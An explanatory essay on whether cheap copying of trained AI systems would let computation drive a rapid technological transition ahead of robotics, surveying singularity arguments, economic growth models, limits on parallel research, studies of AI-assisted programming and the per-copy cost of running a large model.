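# Software Copying and the Singularity: Would Computation or Robotics Drive a Rapid Transition?

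## What does the argument claim, and where does it come from?

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technology advances too fast for people to follow or steer. In mathematics a singularity is a point where some quantity goes to infinity, but most people who use the word about technology mean nothing so literal. The usual candidate for a cause is artificial intelligence that speeds up research, including research on AI. One argument about how this would unfold holds that computation would do the driving and robots would come along behind, because a trained AI system is a file, and files copy almost for free. Set out in steps, it goes like this:

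1. Software can hold useful skill, including the skill of doing research.
2. After somebody has paid to train one such system, a further copy costs next to nothing to make and run.
3. The system can try its designs in simulation before anyone builds them.
4. Its copies can spread over the computers that already exist, and over new ones as they arrive.
5. Robots offer no such shortcut, since a factory has to make every one of them.
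6. So computation would drive a rapid transition, and robotics would follow.

No single author lays out all six steps. The list is a reconstruction from several writers, most of whom were arguing about something slightly different.

Building and using an AI model is like starting a restaurant chain whose cooks spend two years in a test kitchen developing a recipe book before it opens. Training, the expensive one-off process that produces the model, is like the work in the test kitchen. The model's weights, the very long list of numbers that make up the finished system, are like the recipe book. Inference, which means running the finished model to do a piece of work, is like cooking dinner from the book. Compute, meaning computing capacity, is like the stoves, and engineers count it in chips or in arithmetic operations (FLOP). A language model's owner counts tokens, units of text about three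 quarters of a word long, as the chain counts plates.

Step 2 covers both copying a model's file and running the copy, and only copying the file is obviously close to free. A running copy is a model loaded on hardware and working. It takes longer to produce than a copy of the file, just as opening a second restaurant takes longer than photocopying a recipe book.

### Where the steps come from

Whether software can have skill at all used to be the contested part of the argument. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher of mind Chalmers (2010) defended the idea with an argument from brain emulation. He argued that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely, and that a close enough simulation would behave as intelligently as the original. For this purpose he measured intelligence purely by behaviour, so the argument doesn't depend on whether the simulation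 understands or feels anything. More recently, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind paper *From AGI to ASI*, mention an AI that ported a 500,000-line codebase from one programming language to another in under two weeks. That is far from the whole range of human skill, but it is an example of a skill that can be stored in a file.

The copying premise goes back at least to Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). He remarked that training a very intelligent machine would cost a great deal but training the next one would cost very little, because one machine can pass the contents of its memory to another. The writers Kaj Sotala and Holden Karnofsky later gave this point much more emphasis. Genewein and colleagues point out that the copy carries memory as well as code, so a system that has spent a month learning a job can be copied to make a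 thousand systems that have all learned it. They also give the plainest statement of step 4, that the same program runs on any sufficiently powerful digital computer and might even move from one to another in the middle of a task.

Simulation has weaker support. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, assumes that a powerful enough computer could simulate every physical process. That would make step 3 true in principle, but not necessarily for a particular drug next year. Genewein and colleagues say precise simulation may not work for weather, living organisms, economies and societies. Where simulation fails, experiments have to run in real time.

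Step 5 is true but proves less than it seems to. Hutter observes that machines and robots in factories will have to make the computers too, so data centres have to be manufactured just as robots do. The argument's contrast between computation and robotics is really between files and machines, and a running copy needs both. The argument still holds, at least for a while, because the world already has a huge stock of general-purpose computers that can take new software today, and no comparable stock of general-purpose robots.

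### Three conclusions that people run together

Step 6 is vaguer than it looks. At least three different claims hide in it:

- *The transition starts in software.* Programming, mathematics and AI research speed up before much changes in factories or on farms.
- *Software alone could carry AI to vastly superhuman levels.* Better algorithms, data and code would do it on a roughly fixed stock of chips.
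- *Software alone could transform the physical economy.* Better designs and instructions would be enough to change how people grow food, build houses and make goods, without a large new population of robots.

The claim about where the transition starts requires only capable software, cheap copies of it, and computers to run them on. It could be true even if the transition stalled a year later.

The claim about superhuman AI concerns an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI progress so much that years of advances happen in months or less. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) describe the outcome as systems whose capabilities far surpass those of humanity as a whole. If this happens while the chips stay fixed, it is called a software intelligence explosion. Easy copying is not enough to cause one. A million copies of a competent programmer would give a lab much more programming labor,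 but whether the gains compound depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find, which formal models of the feedback try to estimate.

Transforming the physical economy takes more than software, because people or machines still have to do the physical work. It is consistent to expect software alone to produce vastly superhuman AI and also to expect that, for the first few years, builders will carry out that AI's plans at the usual speed. Growth that escapes this limit because machines build more machines is called an industrial explosion, and robots are central to it.

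### From Good to Hutter

The British statistician I. J. Good had the order of events in place very early. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then, at many times the expense, one with that of a baby, and then, for a small percentage more, a baby Newton. People would educate the machine, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Science would develop explosively, with giant strides in medicine every month. Robots turn up only afterwards, as low-grade workers that the "main machines" have designed, with their "brains" probably still inside the main machines. So the computation-first picture is there in 1962. Copying isn't. Good thought it desirable that there should eventually be only one such machine, under the control of the United Nations.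 (He guessed 1978 for all this, and added that he might be wrong.)

The famous version came a few years later in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), which Chalmers and others date to 1965. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The argument is about design and does not account for the time it takes to build each machine.

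Solomonoff, an American pioneer of the theory of machine learning, put a clock on it. Suppose $c$ is the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, measured so that $c = 1$ at the start. Let $x$ be the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start, and $R$ the yearly spending on AI computers. Then

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = Rx, \qquad \frac{d \ln x}{dt} = Ac.$$

On the left, the community grows as fast as the money buys machines. On the right, computing gets cheaper faster when more computer scientists are working on it. Solomonoff chose $A = (\ln 2)/4 \approx 0.173$, so that a community of constant size would double the computing power per dollar every four years, roughly the trend he saw in 1985. A community twice as large would do it in two. Combining the equations gives

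$$\frac{dc}{dt} = \frac{A(c^2 - 1)}{2} + R.$$

In ordinary exponential growth, the rate rises in proportion to the quantity itself. Here, because of the $c^2$ term, the rate rises with the square of $c$ once $c$ is large, so $c$ reaches infinity at a finite date. With $R = 1$, which means spending enough each year at starting prices to match the entire human community, Solomonoff got 4.6 years. With $R = 0.1$ he got about 11, and with $R = 0.01$ about 21.5. Cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long, because feedback drives most of the growth.

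He guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985, so ten thousand such machines would cost 100 billion dollars. If the cost halved every four years, it would fall to about 100 million after forty years. Spending ten million a year from then on corresponds to $R = 0.1$, which gives about 11 years to the "infinity point". He did not believe the infinity was real, because infinities in science usually show that the equations have broken down, and he identified the continued fall in computing costs as the critical assumption. He instead expected the community to become a hundred times larger within those 11 years, and asked readers to imagine a century of inventions, from aeroplanes to lasers, arriving in a single year.

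This argument is not mainly about software, though it is often told that way. Transferring the memory is cheap, but each artificial researcher is still a machine that somebody has to buy, and Solomonoff allowed about ten years to construct the first ten thousand duplicates. The equations also include no delay for building chip factories, so $x$ improves as fast as researchers can think. The model supports the idea that artificial researchers could help increase their own numbers, but not the claim that software alone could produce a singularity on a fixed stock of chips.

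The word "singularity" reached a wide audience through the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, whose essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) predicted that progress would become much more rapid once greater-than-human intelligence drove it. Chalmers later noted that people use the word in a loose sense (ever faster change with unpredictable results), a strict sense (speed and intelligence go to infinity), and a core sense that matches Good's intelligence explosion. He used the core sense himself. The loose sense serves better here because it leaves open whether the acceleration comes from intelligence, sheer numbers or factories.

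Chalmers's distinction between speed and intelligence is even more useful. In a speed explosion, computers do the research on faster computers. If each doubling of speed takes them two years of work, the first takes two calendar years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and the series adds up to four years. Chalmers stipulates that this added speed alone does not make the computers more intelligent. That seems right as far as it goes, since a mediocre student running a thousand times faster would finish the homework in seconds and make the same mistakes. A speed explosion and an intelligence explosion could in principle each happen without the other, but they work best together, as when each generation of machines is twice as fast as the last and also 10% more intelligent.

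In a footnote, Chalmers mentions one more possibility, a "population explosion" of artificial researchers, which he finds in Solomonoff. Copying contributes most directly to this one. An argument that starts from easy copying therefore supports an increase in the number of researchers first, and needs further steps to show an increase in intelligence.

Hutter, a computer scientist, continued from Chalmers by asking what would explode, and for whom. He imagines a virtual society of software agents intelligent enough to build their successors, so he largely assumes the first two steps of the argument. If everything inside that society speeds up evenly, the "insiders" notice no change, while the human "outsiders" soon can't follow what they are watching. Hutter asks whether that would count as an intelligence explosion. He also considers a virtual world with fixed computational resources, where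 things are easy to duplicate but faster computers can't be built. He expects new inventions and social arrangements there, but would class most of them as ordinary change.

Hutter looks to hardware for a real explosion. The explosion can go inward, turning a fixed amount of matter into ever better computers, or outward, turning ever more matter into computers of the same quality. Both involve moving matter, and the outward one soon puts the machines in competition with people for resources. The insiders supply the blueprints, and factories build from them. Computation therefore comes first and robotics second, as the argument claims, but the explosion can't get very far without robotics.

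### The digital advantages in *From AGI to ASI*

Hutter also co-wrote *From AGI to ASI*, which gives the fullest recent list of software's advantages over brains. AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means a system at about the median human level on most cognitive tasks. Besides copying and the freedom to change computers, Genewein and colleagues list faster input and output, faster internal processing, larger working memory, and the sharing of experience between instances. Near-identical copies can also pool the raw learning signal, so what one learns can update all of them. All these advantages grow with more compute.

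The paper also requires an artificial superintelligence (ASI) to outperform groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work for ten years on a single problem, and to do it perhaps ten times faster. The ASI may consist of millions of instances, so their number and speed count towards meeting this standard. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to argue that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than today, would fall short of ASI. Chalmers's distinction would still apply to each individual instance. Part of the disagreement over whether copying can produce superintelligence is therefore about whether a very large, very fast organisation counts as superintelligent.

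The paper estimates that effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips, grows about tenfold a year. This figure multiplies annual gains of 1.5 times from cheaper hardware, 2.5 times from rising investment and 3 times from better algorithms, which makes 11.25, rounded down to 10. Over ten years, effective compute would grow by a factor of ten billion, hypothetically enough to replace each AI instance that can run today with more instances than there are people. Only the threefold gain from algorithms comes from software. On its own, it would compound to about 59,000 over ten years, some 170,000 times short of ten billion, and even that assumes algorithms would keep improving at the same pace without more chips to test them on.

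Copying AI researchers looks like a strong answer to the worry that research gets harder as a field matures. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that sustaining Moore's law (the long-run exponential improvement of chips) takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training that many people takes years, but running 20 times as many artificial researchers might take hours if their owner diverts compute from other work, or weeks if new hardware must be installed first.

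The artificial researchers would still have to wait for their experiments, and nobody can speed up the manufacture of better chips without limit. The paper predicts that both constraints would dampen self-improvement. It also presents a more radical hypothesis, which it credits to Alexander Lerchner, another of its authors. Systems that learn mainly from human writing may be unable to form new basic concepts except as people did, by testing ideas against the physical world. If so, intelligence could grow only as fast as empirical science allows, however many copies were running. The paper suggests that large collectives of AI might get past human level anyway. It leaves forecasts of progress in general robotics out of its scope, so it does not estimate how quickly robots would follow.

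## What is gained by copying a trained system, and when do more copies stop helping?

Copying a trained AI system saves the cost of training another one. Each new human worker takes nine months to gestate and then two or even three decades to become productive. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) cites a cost of $216,000 to $252,000 for raising a child to the age of 18 in the United States. Raising the next child costs about the same. The owner of a digital mind, Sotala's term for any mind that runs on a computer, can copy it very quickly and pays only for access to the hardware that the copy runs on.

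Because the owner pays for training only once, it makes sense to spend far more on training one model than anybody would spend on educating one person. A billion-dollar training bill comes to $1,000 a copy if a million copies run. According to *Train once, deploy many*, an essay from the research organisation Epoch AI, companies commonly train leading models on tens of thousands of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, while one running instance needs only a few dozen. Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue there that doubling the compute therefore more than doubles the output. With twice as many chips, a company can run twice as many copies and also train a better model, so that each copy gets more done with the chips it has.

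Copying also lets an employer be more selective. People differ widely in intelligence, conscientiousness and communication skills, so a firm that hires a thousand people gets a mixture. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) point out in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* that with AI, the firm can look for the system that performs best for a given amount of compute and run a thousand copies of it.

*The Duplicator* (Karnofsky, 2021) describes an imaginary machine that makes an instant adult copy of anyone, memories included, at some noticeable cost. Karnofsky thinks much of today's economy revolves around a few people who have far more demands on their time than they can meet. Copies of Jennifer Doudna, a co-inventor of the gene-editing technique CRISPR, could investigate every idea she has no time for, and some could move into physics or computer science. Copies of Beyoncé could each specialise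 in a different genre. At least one would probably make music that people thought better than the original's, and she could then be copied too.

Copies can also share what they learn, as Genewein and colleagues described for near-identical copies. Sotala adds that if skills come in separable modules, a mind that masters one can share that module with all the others, and in the extreme case a whole population could get nearly all its skills from a handful of modules. As Sotala says, it is an open question whether minds can be divided into modules this way, but copying the whole system doesn't depend on the answer.

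Finally, a copy can be temporary. Sotala describes a proposal by Carl Shulman for uploads, which are human minds transferred to a computer. An employer would save a snapshot of the upload when it was rested and motivated, run it until it began to tire, delete it, and start again from the snapshot. An AI might not tire, but its owner can still run ten thousand copies for an afternoon and then stop them. Being able to restart from the same point is especially useful for experiments, since nobody can try out a new way of thinking on a person and then restore the old one. Sotala imagines a mind that makes thousands or millions of copies of itself, modifies each one differently, tests them all over an extended period, and deletes those whose changes were harmful or had no effect.

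### Skilled labour that investment can multiply

Economists call a thing non-rival if one party can use it without leaving less for another, as with a recipe but not a stove. In 1990 Paul Romer made the non-rivalry of ideas central to growth theory. In his model, as *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* recounts, output per person stands for the level of technology and grows at a rate proportional to the amount of research. Charles Jones objected in 1995 that the number of researchers had risen enormously over the century but the growth rate had not. One common explanation is that ideas get harder to find, as they did with Moore's law.

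A person's skill is rival in practice. A surgeon can put knowledge into a textbook that anyone may read, but can perform only one operation at a time, and training a reader to become another surgeon takes years. A factory can make more machines in weeks, but most machines have very little skill. AI labour would be both skilled and reproducible. The weights are non-rival, like the knowledge in the textbook. A running copy is still rival because the chips it occupies can't do anything else in the meantime, but investors can buy more chips.

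According to Karnofsky, for most of history more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. Economic models of this loop predict accelerating growth, and he thinks they fit the data for the last 5,000 years reasonably well, though he notes that this is debatable. The loop ended with the demographic transition, when people began having fewer children as they grew richer. The duplicator would restore it, because output could again be turned into more people.

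In Karnofsky's worked example, 100 people produce 100 units of resources, every ten units are enough to make one more duplicate, and the group's new ideas raise productivity by 5%. A year later there are 110 people, each of whom produces 1.05 units. Growth looks modest for a while, but eventually the numbers get too large for the spreadsheet to display. When Karnofsky made the population grow only exponentially, the spreadsheet ran for about a thousand simulated years without trouble.

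Erdil and Besiroglu put the argument in a form that shows what it depends on. Their model of an economy with AI workers is

$$Y = A K^{\beta}, \qquad \frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{-\phi} I^{\lambda}.$$

Here $Y$ is output, $A$ is the level of technology, and $K$ is the stock of everything that investment can add to, which now includes AI workers as well as machines. The exponent $\beta$ determines how much output rises when $K$ does. In the second equation, $I$ is the investment in research, $\phi$ measures how fast ideas get harder to find as technology advances, and $\lambda$ measures how much research speeds up when more of it happens at once.

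Suppose $K$ and $I$ both grow at rate $g$. Technology can then grow steadily only if $I^{\lambda}$ rises as fast as $A^{\phi}$, so $A$ must grow at $(\lambda/\phi)g$ and output at $(\lambda/\phi + \beta)g$. If $\lambda/\phi + \beta$ is greater than 1, output grows faster than its inputs. Because output funds the next round of inputs, their growth speeds up too. Growth becomes hyperbolic, like the growth in Solomonoff's equations that reached infinity on a finite date.

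For the United States economy, Erdil and Besiroglu take $\lambda/\phi$ to be about 0.32, based on research by the economist Nicholas Bloom and others, so growth accelerates if $\beta$ is above 0.68. While people do the work, $\beta$ is only about 0.3, because investment can't add to human labour, which has an exponent of about 0.7 in the production formula the paper uses for its other calculations. Once AI can do the labour, investment can increase every input. A second factory with its own machines and AI workers should produce as much as the first, which makes $\beta$ about 1. Adding 0.32 gives 1.32, which means that doubling all the inputs would eventually raise output to about two and a half times its original level.

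They also argue that growth could become explosive even if technology stood still, because AI workers would multiply fast enough. By explosive they mean that world output rises more than 30% in a year. At their 2023 estimate of $15,000 for each AI worker equivalent to a human one, an economy that saved and invested a fifth of its output would reach that rate. However, the result is quite sensitive to the price. If the brain does ten times as much computation as they assumed, which they consider possible, the same formula requires the economy to invest all of its output, leaving nothing for consumption. They expect cheaper hardware to help over time.

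All of this assumes AI that can take over nearly every task people now do. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported a small test of something like this assumption, in which it gave six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own work. None met its standard for an employee. This is evidence against treating a copy of a 2026 model as a complete worker, but it is only weak evidence about later models.

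The calculation about AI workers also leaves out the cost of robots for physical tasks and any rise in chip prices as demand grows. It also assumes that people would want much more of the goods and services that already exist. When a country's population doubles, its output may double too, but the extra people consume the extra output. If the extra workers are AIs, the original people have to consume it all, and without new inventions they might run out of things to want. Erdil and Besiroglu see some truth in this objection, at least if AI can't speed up research. They reply that raising everyone in a country to the living standard of its richest residents would multiply output many times without any new technology.

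They estimate about even odds that widespread automation followed by explosive growth will happen by the end of the century, but they warn against confidence because the models are being applied far outside the conditions in which economists have tested them. *The limits to explosive growth*, a sceptical essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, criticises the projection for relying on models that, in their simplest version, have no diminishing returns to capital. Its author also expects an intelligence explosion, but his growth forecasts differ from theirs by orders of magnitude.

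### A thousand attempts at one problem

The growth models count copies as workers, but whether a thousand copies do the work of a thousand people depends a lot on the job.

The easiest way to use many copies is to give them all the same problem. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is $1-(1-p)^n$. If $p$ is 1%, a hundred attempts give a 63% chance that at least one is right. But about 99 of them will be wrong, and someone has to find a correct one among them.

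In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), researchers let language models attempt the same problems many times. One test used SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real issues from software projects. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt at each and 56% with 250 attempts at each, while the best system that made only a single attempt solved 43%. These models are long out of date, but a weaker model given many attempts can still outperform a stronger one given only one.

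However, solving three and a half times as many issues took 250 times as many attempts. If the model had had a 15.9% chance of solving each issue on every attempt, the probability of failing a given issue 250 times in a row would have been less than one in a quintillion, and the model would have solved them all. It failed to solve 44% of them, so the issues must have differed greatly in difficulty, and running more copies of the same model didn't help with the hardest ones.

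This experiment also had a big advantage because the computer could test each attempt to see whether the program worked. Formal mathematical proofs can be checked automatically too. For problems without an automatic check, the experiment used majority voting and reward models, which are trained to score answers. Both methods stopped improving much after several hundred attempts. More votes don't help when the model's most common answer is wrong. If a model gives the right answer 20% of the time and the same wrong answer 35% of the time, the right answer might win by luck with ten votes, but it will almost certainly lose with ten thousand.

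A check that makes occasional mistakes can cause nearly as much trouble. Suppose the model solves a hard problem once in a thousand attempts, and the checker accepts every correct answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. It will accept about eleven answers, only one of which is correct. Running a million attempts doesn't improve the ratio. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), a technical paper on dividing compute between producing answers and checking them, advises people who rely on automatic checks for safety-related decisions to measure the error rate again whenever they change the model that produces the answers. It also warns against assuming that a majority of AI judges will converge on the truth.

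Copies can also work as a team of agents, AI systems that take a series of actions towards a goal. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared several ways to organise such teams. Teams without a central manager did 9.2% better than a single agent at navigating changing websites, where it helps to explore in several directions at once. On planning tasks, in which each step has to respect the ones before it, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by between 39% and 70%. Mistakes also spread more in teams where no agent checked the work before passing it on.

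These tests used a fixed computation budget, so each extra agent left less for the others, and messages between agents used some of what remained. The results show that splitting a budget among copies can be worse than giving it all to one. The experiment did not test how a team would perform if chips were added along with every agent.

### A thousand researchers on one programme

A lab can divide a research project into smaller problems. Models of economic growth usually assume that the pace of research is proportional to $L^{\lambda}$, where $L$ is the number of researchers and $\lambda$ measures the returns to parallel labour, as in Erdil and Besiroglu's equation. If $\lambda$ were 1, a thousand times as many researchers would make progress a thousand times as fast. If it were 0.5, they would make progress only about 32 times as fast, since the speedup would be the square root of 1,000.

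| Researchers multiplied by | Pace at λ = 1 | Pace at λ = 0.75 | Pace at λ = 0.5 | Pace at λ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.6 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 178 | 32 | 5.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 31,600 | 1,000 | 32 |

The value for AI research is disputed, and much depends on it. Even at 0.5, copying could be worthwhile if the extra researchers were cheap enough, because it would still produce 32 times the progress.

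One reason to expect a value below 1 is duplicated effort. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, a summary of his paper *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, the economist Phil Trammell (2026) observes that a society with twice as much labour, capital and land can make at least twice as many goods by doing everything twice. Two research teams can also do the same work twice, but a second copy of a blueprint is worth almost nothing to people who have the first. Ideas are non-rival, which makes them valuable but also makes it pointless to discover them again. Copies that start out identical are especially likely to have the same idea, unless somebody gives them different jobs.

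The remedy is to have the copies try different approaches, and how well this works depends on the stage of the project. Nelson's *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), a RAND study of weapons development for the US Air Force, recommended parallel projects in the early, cheaper stages, especially when the technical advance sought was large. If nobody knows which of twenty approaches will work and each costs little to try, trying them all at once saves years. Building twenty complete aircraft to find out which flies best is harder to justify because each one is expensive.

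Some steps also have to wait for others. Sotala quotes a rule from computer science called Amdahl's law. If a fraction $f$ of a job can run in parallel, then $n$ processors speed it up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/n}.$$

If 90% of a research project can run in parallel, ten copies finish it about 5 times as fast as one, a thousand copies finish it about 9.9 times as fast, and no number of copies can make it 10 times as fast. Sotala adds a reply from another computer scientist, John Gustafson, that people with more processors tend to take on larger problems, and that mostly the parallel part grows. A thousand copies might not finish one study any sooner, but they could carry out a thousand studies in the same time.

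Trammell thinks that the usual formula understates such limits because $L^{\lambda}$ has no ceiling. For any $\lambda$ above zero, the formula implies that enough researchers could advance technology at any speed. He gives the example of trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

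He therefore adds another quantity, "parallelization technology", meaning the tools and methods for dividing up research, coordinating it and combining the results. Examples include an accurate simulator of the production line, which would let engineers test many changes at once, and software that manages teams of AI agents. Useful research effort is then limited by whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the tools for using them. Suppose that at $\lambda = 0.5$ today's tools could absorb a hundred times today's researchers. Increasing the number of researchers a hundredfold would then make progress ten times as fast, but increasing it further, even to a million times today's number, would add no more speed.

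Researchers can also improve the tools, and Trammell's forecast depends on how quickly they do so. If the tools improve at least as fast as the supply of research effort grows, the ceiling makes no difference. If they improve more slowly than that, but faster than technology in general, an explosion comes later and builds up more slowly. If they improve only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate once without making growth accelerate indefinitely. Trammell doesn't claim to know which case is right. He writes that the relevant number has barely been studied, and suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined research problem for a fixed time to see when extra agents stop being useful.

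Shared errors are another limit, and this one is peculiar to copies. If eleven independent reviewers are each right 80% of the time, a majority of them will be right about 99% of the time. If the reviewers are identical copies that all make the same mistakes, the majority is right 80% of the time, and ten of the eleven might as well have stayed switched off. Real copies fall somewhere between, since they can get different instructions and see different material. There is a standard formula for this from statistics. When each pair of errors has correlation $c$, averaging $n$ judgments is worth

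$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)c}$$

independent ones. At a correlation of just 0.1, a thousand copies are worth about ten independent reviewers, and a million copies are worth about ten as well.

Trammell considers this a severe limitation of present systems. Every instance of a model could be as clever as Einstein, he writes, but a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects the limitation to ease because developers can alter an artificial network much more freely than anyone can alter a brain, and might eventually build AI teams with more varied minds than human teams have.

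AI researchers may also be easier to organise than people. New instances can begin with the same background knowledge and read each other's experiment logs, and Trammell assumes they won't be tempted to leave and found a competitor. Sotala suggests that copies with a shared goal and no self-interest would avoid the free-riding that troubles large human groups. Trammell thinks these advantages could produce a large one-time jump in how many researchers can usefully work together. He still considers a technological explosion likely once AI can do the research, but he objects to the standard case for it, and especially to forecasts of when it will come.

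### What happened after the code was written

Programming is the best place to test these ideas in practice, because companies already use AI heavily for it and the work leaves detailed records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a package of proposed changes to a program, and merging it adds those changes to the main version.

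By April 2026 the average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 of early 2025. The typical pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers had not met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. But part of the increase came from company-wide changes. By comparing developers with colleagues in the same months, He and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied pull requests by 1.46, though some of their other methods gave smaller and less certain effects. The company was also unusually keen on AI and did not limit spending on the tools, so He and colleagues regard their estimates as an upper bound rather than an industry average.

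Human review did not keep up with the increase in pull requests. Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier number, but the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that got a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. Automatic review by AI grew from about 19% to 84%. Pull requests labelled as AI-written also took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging than comparable ones from the same author in the same month.

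So the company handed much of its code review to software, as it had already done with writing code. He and colleagues found no sign of immediate harm. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, but developers didn't undo a larger share of the changes afterwards. The share of changes undone is a fairly crude measure of quality, because it misses faults that take years to appear and code that nobody understands well enough to maintain. AI reviewers would probably miss these problems too if they have the same blind spots as the AI authors.

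Human attention is also declining elsewhere, although not in quite the same way. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. The share of pull requests without detectable AI involvement that got a formal human review held steady at about 80%, but reviewers made fewer comments per thousand lines on pull requests of every type.

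*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measures how AI tools affected developers' output, from saved changes to finished releases, using data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. It compares each developer who took up an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types, raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%. But the number of projects a developer worked on rose by only 50%, and the number of releases (finished versions for people to use) by 30%.

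Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinkage with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before it with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two. This number measures how easily one input can replace another, and 0.25 is low, which means that the scarcer input largely sets the limit. To get a feeling for it, suppose that code and human effort matter equally at some stage and that the amount of human effort stays the same. If AI multiplies the code by $x$, output is multiplied by

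$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}x^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{-1/3}.$$

Doubling the amount of code raises output by 21%, and an unlimited amount raises it by 26%. These figures show how quickly extra copies can stop helping when the person who handles the next stage is busy. They aren't a forecast, because the actual weights differ from stage to stage and AI also helps with some of the later stages.

The limit could loosen if AI wrote code that needed less checking, or took over more of the later stages. Copies can review, test and package software as well as write it, and the company that He and colleagues studied was already moving in that direction. Both studies measure AI working among people in 2026 and earlier, not what a lab staffed entirely by AI could do. Demirer and colleagues also had data mostly on public projects, with little on quality and none on software that companies write for their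 own use.

After an app is released, people still have to want it. Demirer and colleagues looked at four large app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. Releases of new apps had increased since the middle of 2025, although hardly at all in one of the four. Total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't risen in any of them, and a growing share failed to find even a modest audience. Either many of the additional apps weren't very good or people hadn't yet discovered the good ones, and the data don't show which. Better models could fix poor quality, but if people lack the time to try new apps, more copies of the programmer will only increase the number of apps competing for that time.

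## What does one more working copy cost?

All these extra programmers and researchers need computers to run on, but copying the model file is easy. Mistral Large 4, a model from the French company Mistral, has 1.05 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. At one byte each, they take up about 1.05 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection can send the file to another data centre in about 14 minutes.

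The chips running Mistral Large 4 have to hold all its weights in their own fast memory, which takes more than a terabyte. The model uses only 49 billion of its parameters for any one token, which saves a lot of arithmetic, but the selection changes from token to token, so the rest have to stay in memory too. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), part of a scenario of very fast AI progress called AI 2027, lists Nvidia's B200 chip with 192 gigabytes of memory and an ownership cost of about $50,000. Six of these chips could hold the weights with almost no room to spare. Suppose a company uses eight, at a cost of $400,000.

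If the chips run continuously for four years, that comes to about $11.40 an hour. Most of the cost of a running copy comes from occupying the chips. Electricity costs only about $1.10 an hour, assuming 8 cents a kilowatt-hour and 1.7 kilowatts a chip, Dean's figure for peak use in a data centre.

### How many copies can share the chips

Using eight chips for a single conversation would be very wasteful. To produce each token, the chips have to read weights from memory, and with only one conversation they spend most of their time reading rather than calculating. Each time they read the weights, they can also use them to calculate the next token for many other conversations. Engineers call the conversations processed together a batch. They share one set of weights, but each needs its own memory for the KV cache, which stores intermediate results from the text so far. Each conversation counts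 as a running copy because each can do a different job.

If a hundred copies share the eight chips, each costs about 11 cents an hour. Adding another copy costs almost nothing until the chips' memory is full. The next copy then requires $400,000 of new hardware.

Sharing also weakens an old objection about energy. In *On the simulation (and energy costs) of human intelligence*, the roboticist Winfield calculates that the Go champion Lee Sedol burned about 170 Calories in a two-hour match against the program AlphaGo in 2016, and that AlphaGo used around 50,000 times as much. Winfield conjectures that any serious simulation of a person would always use more energy than the person does. That may be true, but a language model can do some of a person's work without simulating the person. A hundred copies that share 13.6 kilowatts use 136 watts each, which is about 1.4 times the power used by somebody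 who eats 2,000 Calories a day, though this comparison ignores how much each of them gets done.

An operator can also trade copies for speed. Dean gives the example of a hypothetical 2027 chip that has 17.8 terabytes of memory and runs a model with 10 trillion parameters. At half a byte per parameter, the weights take up 5 terabytes. Dean sets some memory aside for other purposes, which leaves 11 terabytes for KV caches, enough for 440 copies. To produce one token for each copy, the chip has to read the weights and all the caches, a total of 16 terabytes. It can read 720 terabytes a second, so each copy produces 45 tokens a second. A thousand of these chips would run 440,000 copies.

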